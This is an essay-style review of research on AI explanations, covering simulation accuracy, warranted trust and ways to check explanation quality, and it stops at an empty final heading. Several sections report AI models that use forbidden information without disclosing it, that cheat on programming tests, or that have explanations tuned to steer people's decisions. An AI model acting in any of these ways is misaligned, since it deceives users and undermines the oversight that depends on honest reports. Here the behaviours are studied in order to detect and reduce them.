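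*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of an AI's advice and its explanation separately. The study gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37% on their own, 50% with the AI's answer and 49% with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. A larger comparison on the same kind of puzzle, with 20 people in each group, also found no significant benefit from explanations over the answer alone.

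### Where explanations helped

The same researchers got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group again had 20 people. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. In the table, recovery means rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and choosing the correct one.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Recovery from wrong advice | Correct decisions |
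|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved decisions by 24 percentage points compared with the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from people accepting right advice more often, and 8 from correcting wrong advice more often. People with these explanations were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

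One possible reason for the difference is that a reader can check a written argument step by step against the text of a logic question, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The groups were small, and the two experiments used different AI systems, so the type of task may not be the only cause.

The LSAT result also shows underreliance. People who saw only the AI's answer rejected more than a third of its right answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, although this varies with context. Where underreliance is the main problem, an explanation can improve decisions simply by making people more willing to accept advice.

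Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate in advance whether explanations could help. Let $R_X$ be the expected score of an ideal agent who sees all the information in a case, and $R_{A^H}$ the score of an ideal agent who sees only the decision a person made without the explanation. The difference,

$$R_X - R_{A^H},$$

is the value of the information that people are not yet using. If it is close to zero, no explanation of the case can improve decisions much, whatever its simulation accuracy.

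They applied this to two earlier experiments. In the first, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without explanations. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions reflected, and they changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in either direction.

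Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about how the model works, so they would have done little to improve people's scores on a simulation test, and most of the benefit may have had little to do with understanding the model. Perhaps the highlights made people read more carefully or take the AI more seriously.

Feedback may matter as much as the explanation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did about 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they had both explanations and feedback, it did about 0.30 standard deviations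 better, though the plausible range for this estimate included zero.

This makes sense, because feedback on decisions shows people when the model is wrong, while feedback in a simulation test usually shows them only what the model answered. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision and still found no gain from explanations, although 20 decisions may be too few for people to learn much.

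Knowledge of the model can still be useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites a 2019 experiment in which teams did better when people had an accurate idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. Knowing where an AI fails is a kind of predictive knowledge, but an ordinary simulation score doesn't measure it.

### Training explanations for better decisions

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that trained explanations to raise simulation accuracy and then measured the decisions people made with them, though one may exist. The training experiments described earlier measured how well language models could predict the task model's outputs. Lage and colleagues optimised decision trees with human readers, and timed the readers' predictions.

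*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to optimising explanations for measured human understanding, but it trained them to improve people's decisions instead. It then tested the explanations on people, who judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations listed things to look for, such as a certain kind of phrasing, without stating an answer.

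Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw ordinary explanations. These volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers used the decisions to train a program that predicts how people will respond to a given post and explanation. They then trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations that scored well with this program. Leaving aside penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model, the reward was

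$$\log S(a = y \mid x, e),$$

where $S$ is the predicted probability that a person who sees post $x$ and explanation $e$ will choose the correct label $y$.

A reward for forward simulation would compare the reader's answer with the model's output instead of the correct label. An ideal explanation could do well on both rewards by making clear what the model will answer and when that answer is wrong. But a reader who believes the explanation will give the same answer when predicting the model as when judging the post. When the model is wrong, that answer can earn only one of the two rewards.

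In the final experiment, 1,277 people judged new posts. Those who saw the trained explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those who saw only the posts. With explanations from the untrained model, or from versions trained on people's preferences or on the model's own accuracy, people were right between 51% and 55% of the time. In a second test, people guessed an American politician's party from a speech, and were right 61.7% of the time with trained explanations and 50.7% without any.

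This is good evidence that optimising an imperfect proxy can help with the real goal. Given two explanations of the same post, the program identified the one that had led to better decisions only 64% of the time, though this figure rests on about four human decisions per explanation. Training against the program still clearly improved people's decisions. Shu and colleagues tested people only on the finished model, so the result does not show whether further training would have helped or harmed them.

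The trained model had apparently learned to hint at the answer. For AI-written posts, 81% of its explanations pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with under 40% for every other method. Such hints would count as label leakage in a simulation test, but they are useful in a decision whenever they are right. The experiment had no group that saw only the model's verdict. A language model playing the part of a participant was right 76% of the time, so a plain verdict might have helped people more than any of the explanations.

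## Simulation accuracy and trust

Researchers distinguish reported trust, which is what people say about a system, from trusting behaviour, such as accepting its recommendations, because the two can differ. One officer may tell the bank that the task model is trustworthy and still overrule it, while another may accept its recommendation only because they are in a hurry. Neither reported trust nor trusting behaviour shows whether the trust is warranted, meaning that people trust the system because it is trustworthy.

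### Measuring trust

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, measured both stated trust and trusting behaviour. Their 162 participants answered questions about stroke risk, rainfall and water safety. After answering, they saw the answer of a system called SAL3 and could switch to it. Switching counted as trusting behaviour. At the end, participants rated statements such as "I trust the system".

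SAL3 was a random classifier whose answers were right half the time. Some participants also saw a reason for each answer, for instance that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. The reasons drew on real data but had nothing to do with how SAL3 chose its answers. Seeing a reason roughly doubled the odds that a participant would switch to SAL3's answer and multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by about 2.7, although random answers gave no grounds for more trust.

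*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in relation to a contract, something specific the model should do. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept being vulnerable to its actions. The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A loan officer might trust the model to treat similar applicants alike but not to identify who will repay. *Trust in AI* (2024) argues that people relying on AI usually need to predict whether a model is correct, whereas forward simulation tests only whether they can predict what it will do.

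Because this definition is causal, the best way to measure warranted trust is to change the model's reliability and see whether people's trust changes with it. An officer who trusts an accurate model only because of its polished screen would trust an inaccurate one with the same screen just as much. Such trust is appropriate only by luck, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that research on explanations fails to measure even these basic distinctions.

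A simpler check is to count how often people accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the earlier symbols for advice that is right ($p$), right advice accepted ($a$) and wrong advice rejected ($r$),

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{pa + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

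Of the two invented explanations compared earlier, explanation A had the higher simulation accuracy, but its false trust is 25%, compared with about 12% for explanation B. False trust also depends on the model's own accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, people who accept all its answers have a false trust of only 5%. The measure is therefore useful mainly for comparing explanations of the same model on the same cases.

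### How predictability could distort trust

Suppose the task model recommends approving every loan applicant who earns over $3,000 a month, however much they owe. An explanation states this rule, and the loan officer learns to predict every recommendation. After a few weeks without surprises, the officer may start to find the model dependable, even though it ignores applicants' debts.

Optimising explanations for simulation accuracy could make this worse, because average accuracy gives little weight to exceptions such as the self-employed applicants in the earlier example. Mentioning an exception that affects 3 applicants in 100 can raise a reader's score by at most 3 points, and the score falls if the extra text confuses the reader about more than 3 of the other 97. A search for the highest score may therefore select the shorter rule that omits the exception.

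Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, provide some evidence that feeling able to predict a system is different from being able to do so. They showed 200 people how a simple program classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words and handled negation badly, so it classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples, half misclassified, and predicted the program's output on new sentences. They then rated how predictable the program seemed and how much they trusted it.

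Perceived predictability correlated well with trust (0.56) but hardly at all with the number of correct predictions (0.05). When Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the program's word scores, participants predicted it less accurately, but their ratings of predictability and trust did not change significantly. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, this pattern would worry a bank, because people did not seem to notice that the system had become less predictable.

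An explanation can make a model seem more predictable without making people trust it more. Highlighting important words in colour made the model seem more predictable than showing the same information in a bar chart, but it lowered reported trust.

### Using predictions to spot errors

An officer who knows that heavily indebted applicants often default can also use the income rule to decide which approvals to question. A model with predictable errors is much easier to correct than one with random errors, and an officer who could not predict the errors would have to check every recommendation or none.

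This reply holds only if the explanation covers the cases where the model is wrong and the reader has an independent way to recognise those errors, like the officer who knew that a local factory had reopened.

Some of Schuff and colleagues' results fit the reply. People who trusted the program more predicted its output less accurately, after adjusting for other factors, including how predictable the program seemed. The program had misclassified half of the examples, and participants could judge for themselves whether a review was positive, so those who understood the program best had good reason to distrust it. But the result is a correlation, and attentive participants may have been both better at predicting and more sceptical.

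People may also lose trust too broadly after seeing errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, but that whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. The reply depends on people distrusting the model selectively. If they trust it less overall, they will also reject good advice.

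### A biased model with acceptable rules

In the best-known experiment on this question, *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

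They also generated three sets of simple rules to explain the model. For each set they measured fidelity, the share of the model's outputs that the rules reproduce. Fidelity equals the simulation accuracy of a reader who applies the rules perfectly. Finally, they showed 41 of the students either the model or one set of rules, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
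|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the preferred facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity was almost the same throughout, but trust varied greatly, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the rules showed only correlations. Each group had only about ten students, enough to establish a difference this large but not to measure its exact size.

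Rules can reproduce a model's outputs while hiding which features the model uses, as with the bank that blamed low income for refusals based on postcode. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the rules can match the outputs perfectly if a forbidden feature is perfectly correlated with a permitted one.

They also derive how much fidelity is lost when the correlation is imperfect. Let $L(E,B)$ be the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation $E$ disagrees with the model $B$. Suppose an acceptable model, which avoids the forbidden features, disagrees with $B$ in a share $\epsilon_R$ of cases. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the extra disagreement that comes from describing this second model with acceptable rules only. The best acceptable rules for the second model, $E_+$, then satisfy

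$$L(E_+,B) \le L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A.$$

If $L(E,B)$ is 1%, $\epsilon_R$ is 2% and $\epsilon_A$ is 1%, the misleading rules still reproduce at least 94% of the model's outputs.

The experiment supports both sides. Nearly all the students who could read the actual model, and so could in principle predict it perfectly, distrusted it, as the reply implies they would. But a simulation test on ordinary cases would barely have distinguished the honest rules from the misleading ones. The honest rules had the highest fidelity of the three sets by only 0.7 percentage points, and detecting such a small difference reliably would take several thousand predictions per explanation.

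Another six students could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people can notice the problem when they can choose which comparisons to see.

### What would settle the disagreement

No experiment described here trained explanations for simulation accuracy and then measured people's trust. A good test would vary how strongly the explanations are trained for simulation accuracy and give them to people who also receive the model's advice. It would measure reported trust, how often people predict the model's outputs, and how often they accept them, with right and wrong outputs counted separately. It should also include two task models that are equally predictable but not equally accurate, because the less accurate one warrants less trust.

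If predictability distorts trust, stronger training should make people accept more wrong advice and trust both models about equally. If the reply is right, people who get better at predicting the errors should reject more of them, and trust in the worse model should fall. The result may well depend on expertise, so the test would need both readers who can recognise a bad recommendation and readers who cannot. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who predicted the model best were worse at correcting its large mistake, which counts somewhat against the reply.

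### Explanations altered to steer decisions

Trust can also go wrong when somebody optimises explanations to produce a particular decision. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: estimating income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting biased text and detecting toxic text. Everyone saw an AI's recommendation and scores showing how much each feature or word supposedly contributed to it. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network to predict each person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores, with accuracy ranging from 65% to 79%.

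They then chose a target decision for each case, started from random scores, and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted that a person would make that decision. They also penalised scores whose sum did not support the AI's recommendation. The method needed no access to the AI, so the new scores contained no information about how the AI worked.

In the harmful version, the target depended on group membership. On the income task, for example, it was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. On three of the four tasks, errors were significantly more unequal between groups among people who saw the altered scores than among those who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations, by at least one of two measures. The effect was marginal on the fourth task, toxic text.

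For the helpful version, the target was a statistical combination of the AI's recommendation and a person's independent judgement, which is often more accurate than either alone. These scores significantly improved people's accuracy on three tasks. They made no clear difference for toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

The roughly 1,200 participants in this second stage rated altered and ordinary explanations about equally for transparency, usefulness and trust, whether the alteration was harmful or helpful. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. They did not ask participants to pick out the altered explanations, and being asked might have made participants more suspicious. But a bank that relied on its officers' satisfaction ratings would probably have missed the harmful version.

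### Rewarding explanations that convince

Developers often train language models with reward models that score only the text of a response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied how this affects explanations. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B solved algebra problems with a prompt that included the solution and an instruction not to use it. The reward model gave correct answers lower scores if the explanation mentioned using the solution, so a language model could score higher by using it without saying so.

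When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75% to 94%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of this improvement was genuine, because accuracy also rose when the researchers removed the solution. The advantage from having the solution narrowed from 19 percentage points to 15.

A second test gives clearer evidence. The model was told to avoid stereotypes when choosing "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone's profession. Selecting the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical answers from 57% to 72%. Replacing the profession with a neutral word showed that the profession's influence had grown from about 8 percentage points to 21. The share of explanations that mentioned this influence rose only from 23% to 30%.

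Training on the reward model's preferences had a less consistent effect. On the pronoun test, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 14% to 21% with one reward model but stayed at about 13% with another. (Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if removing the forbidden information changed the answer and the explanation had not mentioned it.)

A partial remedy was to check, before scoring a response, whether removing the forbidden information changed the answer and, if it did, to add a sentence to the response admitting that the model had used that information. With the reward model that had done the most harm, this cut unfaithful explanations on the pronoun test from 21% to 11–12%, depending on the version. On the algebra test, one version cut them from 27% to 24% and the other did not help.

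Cheah and Siegel (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted random words or a user's opinion into prompts and directly rewarded models for mentioning the insertions that affected their answers. Models learned to do this, but the skill carried over only weakly from one kind of insertion to the other. The choice of reward matters because reinforcement learning can also make a model more persuasive. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that it made even small models significantly better at persuasion, though they studied arguments in general, not explanations of a model.

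### Explanations with little content

People can also approve of explanations that tell them almost nothing. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security pensions. During practice, one group received useful explanations of the correct answers, another received empty explanations that added no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without help. People who had seen the useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had seen the empty ones, who did no better than those who had seen none. Participants nevertheless rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying.

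In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), 50 people chose a driving route and then saw an AI recommend another, usually a longer one. The explanations gave almost no justification for the route, but used styles that people tend to like or overlook. Of the participants, 88% changed their minds at least once. A long, vague explanation and a selective comparison each succeeded more than 43% of the time, while a plain table recommending the wrong route succeeded about 11% of the time. The table also ranked the routes by speed, so its lower success rate may reflect that useful information as well as its lack of a persuasive style.

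Arguments against an answer may help people resist this effect. Palod and colleagues gave groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems, with answers from an AI that was right half the time.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
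| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument better than those for the full reasoning, which did not change how often people accepted wrong answers and tied for the best overall accuracy. People shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but with only about 100 wrong answers per group, the difference of 7 percentage points from the answer alone could easily be chance. People rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning itself, although a different model wrote the argument afterwards.

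### Approval and simulation

These experiments on approval do not show that training for simulation accuracy would have the same effects. People can approve of an explanation that has no connection to what the model does, but simulation accuracy depends on the model's outputs. SAL3 answered at random, so nobody could use its reasons to predict its next answer. A forward simulation test on new cases would therefore expose some of the explanations that raised trust most. Chen and colleagues found that plausibility hardly correlated with precision, which also suggests that training for approval and training for simulation accuracy would favour different explanations.

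Approval can still influence which explanation is chosen when several predict equally well. In the bail experiment, the search for rules rewarded fidelity but also excluded race and gender and favoured facts the students wanted to see, so it produced rules that were misleading despite their high fidelity. Language models that write explanations have often already been trained on human preferences, so they may produce convincing explanations more readily than awkward but faithful ones. Selecting explanations by simulation accuracy would not remove this bias if the test cases could not distinguish the faithful ones from the merely convincing ones.

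Li and Yin's method could also be applied to simulation. A developer could train the network on people's predictions of the AI's output, then alter the explanation's scores to steer readers towards the correct prediction. If readers saw the altered scores for the same case they had to predict, the scores could reveal the answer, so the developer would need to test readers on new cases to limit this label leakage.

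Ferreira and colleagues' remedy resembles counterfactual simulation because it compares the model's answers to two versions of a prompt. It reduced the problem by giving the reward model behavioural evidence that the text alone did not contain. But, as with planted cues, the researchers knew in advance which information to remove.

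## Choosing and checking measures of explanation quality

Training can make any measure it targets unreliable, so a bank that optimises explanations needs a way to notice when this happens. It could keep some measures out of training, score its goals separately, stop training early, test explanations on synthetic users, or train on officers' decisions instead of their predictions. These responses address different problems, and each can fail.

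### Keeping some measures out of training

A held-out measure is one that developers use only to check the results of training. They can most easily use it to detect scores that are due to luck. If the highest-scoring of fifty equally good explanations gets 95% on 20 applications, testing it on new ones will show that its real simulation accuracy is closer to 80%. New applications won't expose label leakage, because an explanation writer that leaks answers can leak them on any application. The bank would need a different kind of measure to detect that, such as whether officers make better decisions.

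The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a measure to accept or reject finished models is much safer than training on it. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that writes good explanations, and a check passes 90% of the good models and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 runs, 45 good models and 10 bad ones pass. If a developer repeats the training until a model passes, that model has a 45/55, or 82%, chance of being good, however many attempts it takes. If the developer trains on the check instead, nearly every model may learn to pass, and the chance could fall back to 50%.

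The check is much less useful when good writers are rare. If only one run in 100 produces a good writer, a writer that passes has a 4% chance of being good. The calculation also assumes that the check does not influence later runs. This assumption fails if developers study each failure and adjust the reward before trying again, because they are then slowly optimising for the check by hand.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies, and that some proxies are more useful in training than held back for evaluation. But only measures left out of training can provide an independent check afterwards, so the bank cannot use officers' decisions, its most relevant measure, for both purposes.

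A held-out measure can share a flaw with the training measure. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested whether hidden tests could catch AI models that cheat on programming problems. The method mostly worked, but in three cases a model's shortcut passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. No other cheating solution passed every hidden test of an unambiguous problem. Similarly, if two sets of loan applications both contain few self-employed people, both could fail to reveal that a rule doesn't work for them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that tests run before deployment cannot detect problems that arise only once a system changes its surroundings, for instance when applicants start responding to explanations.

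### Scoring each goal separately

Averaging the measures can hide the conflict that the bank most needs to see. In the invented comparison earlier, explanation A had a simulation accuracy of 95% and led to correct decisions 75% of the time. For explanation B, the figures were 80% and 86.25%. The averages are 85% for A and about 83% for B, so A ranks higher even though it leads to worse decisions.

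Results for a single goal may also need to be split by type of case. In Shu and colleagues' experiment on detecting AI-written posts, people who saw only the posts were right about 55% of the time on human-written posts and 45% on AI-written ones. All five comparison methods for writing explanations raised accuracy on human-written posts to between 60% and 63%, but none raised it above 50% on AI-written posts. Their small overall gains came largely from explanations that made posts seem human-written. The explanations trained on human decisions did better on both kinds, at 67% and 61%.

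One of those comparison methods, training on people's preferences, produced explanations that people preferred to untuned ones from commercial models 62% of the time. But people who saw these explanations did no better on AI-written posts than people who saw no explanation. A score that averaged preference with accuracy would have rewarded the method for producing explanations people liked.

Even objective scores for the same answers can lead to different conclusions. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, useful explanations significantly raised participants' bonuses compared with no explanations, but did not significantly reduce their average error. The bonus fell by a quarter of its full value for each year of error, so a four-year error and an eight-year error both earned nothing. A bank should therefore choose its scoring rule before it sees the results.

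Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose a separate measure for each of five purposes: improving a model, teaching people, calibrating their reliance on AI, recommending actions, and keeping users engaged. For recommended actions, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Follows} \times \text{Benefit}],$$

where Follows is 1 if a person takes the advice and 0 otherwise. If 60% of applicants follow a simple plan worth $100 to each of them, the score is $60. A plan worth $500 that only 10% follow scores $50. Reporting both parts as well as their product would show whether a plan needs to be more useful or easier to follow.

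Separate scores often disagree, so somebody has to decide which matters most. They also produce more false alarms. If the bank makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed. Setting a few limits in advance, such as a minimum share of wrong advice that officers must reject, reduces both problems.

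### Stopping early

Early stopping is meant for cases where moderate optimisation helps but further optimisation does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule that provably stops optimisation before it becomes harmful, if the developer knows roughly how far the proxy could be from the true goal.

They describe a policy by a list $\eta$ of how often it takes each action in each situation. The reward for a policy is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true goal each correspond to a direction, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. Training first moves in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a limit (no action can have a negative frequency, for example), it has to continue along that limit, which may lead away from the true goal.

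Suppose the true goal is at most an angle $\theta$ from the proxy, and the next step of training makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy. The step could then be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ away from the true goal. Once that sum exceeds 90°, the step might do harm, which happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. In terms of quantities a developer can measure, training should stop when

$$\frac{J(\eta_{i+1}) - J(\eta_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

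where $J$ is the policy's proxy reward and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the most that $J$ can rise per unit of change in the policy. If $\theta$ is 30°, the developer stops when each unit of change gains less than half of this maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent had to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also stopped many harmless runs too soon, and the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed.

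The bank has no obvious way to calculate this angle for explanations. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expensive evaluations of the true goal, such as expert judgements. A bank that can afford those evaluations could also use them directly, by stopping the optimisation when their results get worse.

*EvalStop* (2026) later took this more direct approach, monitoring a separate evaluation score during training and stopping when it indicates over-optimisation. Training loss cannot replace this score because it falls in both healthy and over-optimised runs. In a simulated workload where 60% of the jobs that used reinforcement learning from human feedback were over-optimising, 98% of the runs the method flagged were over-optimising. But when it checked only once every 30% of a run, it stopped runs so late that it saved less than 1% of the time. More frequent checks could save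 more computing time than they use, although this may not hold for the bank, whose checks need officers as well as computers.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector found signs of reward hacking. The resulting model beat one trained with a KL penalty, which limits how far a model may move from its starting point. This suggests that stopping at the right time can preserve improvements that a constant penalty would prevent. However, GPT-4 judged the results and was also the reference for identifying reward hacking, so a flaw in its judgement could have affected both.

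### Testing explanations on synthetic users

The methods above check a measure that someone has already chosen. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) addresses the earlier problem of finding out what kind of explanation a task needs. Its pipeline has six parts: a set of properties that explanations might have, a task, a synthetic user, an AI function to explain, a method for producing explanations with each property, and a final test with people.

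In the demonstration, every explanation was a list of weights showing how much each input mattered. A faithful list reproduced the AI's outputs closely, a sparse one had few non-zero weights, and a robust one changed little between similar cases. The synthetic user was a decision tree limited to two questions in a row and trained on only ten examples. A second version of the user, representing people in a hurry, combined only the two largest weights with the inputs.

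The best property for an explanation to have depended on the task. Faithful explanations were best for detecting whether the AI had used a forbidden input. Robust ones were best for judging whether a change to the input would raise or lower a score. For predicting the AI's output, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well, but the synthetic user in a hurry did better with sparse ones.

To check these predictions, Nofshin and colleagues asked people to diagnose imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten in each group. Across all participants, 7 of the 17 predicted differences were significant, and none was significantly reversed. Under time pressure, none of the five predictions held. Among the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 held, but the researchers picked this half by its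 scores on the same test. Selecting people this way removes much of the ordinary variation and makes the groups look more distinct.

Participants' written strategies showed that some people given robust explanations judged changes well because they ignored the explanations, which hardly varied, and worked out the AI's behaviour from the examples. A developer who saw only the scores would have concluded that the explanations were informative. The study replaced the AI with an "alien researcher" to avoid differences in trust, so it did not test overreliance.

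Newer projects have made the synthetic users more realistic. *CoAX* (2026) models the strategies people use when they read weighted inputs. Its model was developed from one study with people and checked in another. *Rules or Weights?* uses a cognitive model to compare two forms of explanation. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as the readers, which allows much larger experiments, but the paper presents them as an approximation that does not replace human studies.

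In the broadest test so far, Kenny and colleagues adapted five earlier human studies, had 14 AI models take the participants' place, and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65. The average was lowest, at 0.51, for rating how willing a rejected loan applicant would be to follow a plan. In the study on improving a model, where the explanations had made little difference to people, two recent Claude models had a correlation of −0.50.

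Synthetic users can rank explanations correctly even if they get the scores wrong. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the synthetic users' error. The order of two explanations is safe if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

Suppose officers make 74% of decisions correctly with one explanation and 70% with another. If tests with synthetic users overestimate these figures by 10 and 12 percentage points, the first explanation still scores higher, at 84% against 82%. If they overestimate the second figure by 16 points instead, the second explanation scores higher, at 86%. Such tests are therefore better for ruling out explanations that are much worse than for choosing between close competitors.

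Some of the correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. The reliance study ranked only three conditions, so a random order has a 50% chance of reaching a correlation of at least 0.5. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5. Kenny and colleagues report that 100 samples recovered about 93% of pairwise orders, but these were the models' own orders from the full data. Extra samples make a model's ranking more stable but don't show whether people would agree with it.

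Synthetic users can also change in ways that people would not. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that two simulated people with the same description could start to act like different people when they used different versions of an AI system. A higher satisfaction score for one version might mean only that its simulated user had become easier to please. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recommends comparing synthetic users with a simple baseline that predicts people's answers from their demographics, since a language model that cannot beat this baseline adds little.

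Shu and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of reader can matter. They repeated their training with decisions from a language model, which, unlike people, could already recognise most AI-written posts. Explanations trained on its decisions helped people reach 55% accuracy, compared with 64% for those trained on human decisions.

### Training on decisions

Training explanations to improve people's decisions removes the gap between predicting what a model will do and knowing when to follow it, but it requires many human decisions. Shu and colleagues spent four months collecting these decisions, even though the participants were unpaid volunteers and every post had a known author. A bank would need loan officers' time and might wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

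The method still optimises a proxy, because Shu and colleagues trained on a program's predictions of human decisions. The program predicted that people would decide correctly 71.2% of the time with the explanations trained against it, but they did so only 63.7% of the time. It didn't overestimate accuracy for explanations from the other three training methods. This is what one would expect if training had partly exploited the program's errors. The program's average error across all four methods was 4.5 percentage points, which understates its 7.5-point error on the explanations trained against it. People's decisions still improved substantially, so the proxy was useful.

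Even perfect measurements of officers' decisions would not show what applicants do next. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) studied people who change their behaviour after reading an explanation in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*. Suppose an insurer's explanation implies that installing a $200 tracking device will cut a driver's premium by $300, but the real reduction is only $100. A driver who trusts the explanation and installs the device will lose $100.

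Let $g$ be the insurer's model, $f$ the simpler model that the explanation gives the customer, $x_0$ the customer's present situation and $x$ a possible change. Vo and colleagues prove that the explanation can be safe for every possible cost of changing only if

$$f(x_0) - f(x) \le g(x_0) - g(x)$$

for every change that would really lower the premium. In other words, it must never overstate the saving. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this. A safer explanation recommends a specific change and states the exact premium that would follow. Customers can then compare the saving with their own costs, and in the theory they either follow the advice or do nothing. Real customers might try something else, and a lower premium does not guarantee a better outcome later, such as fewer accidents.

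### A protocol for the loan officer

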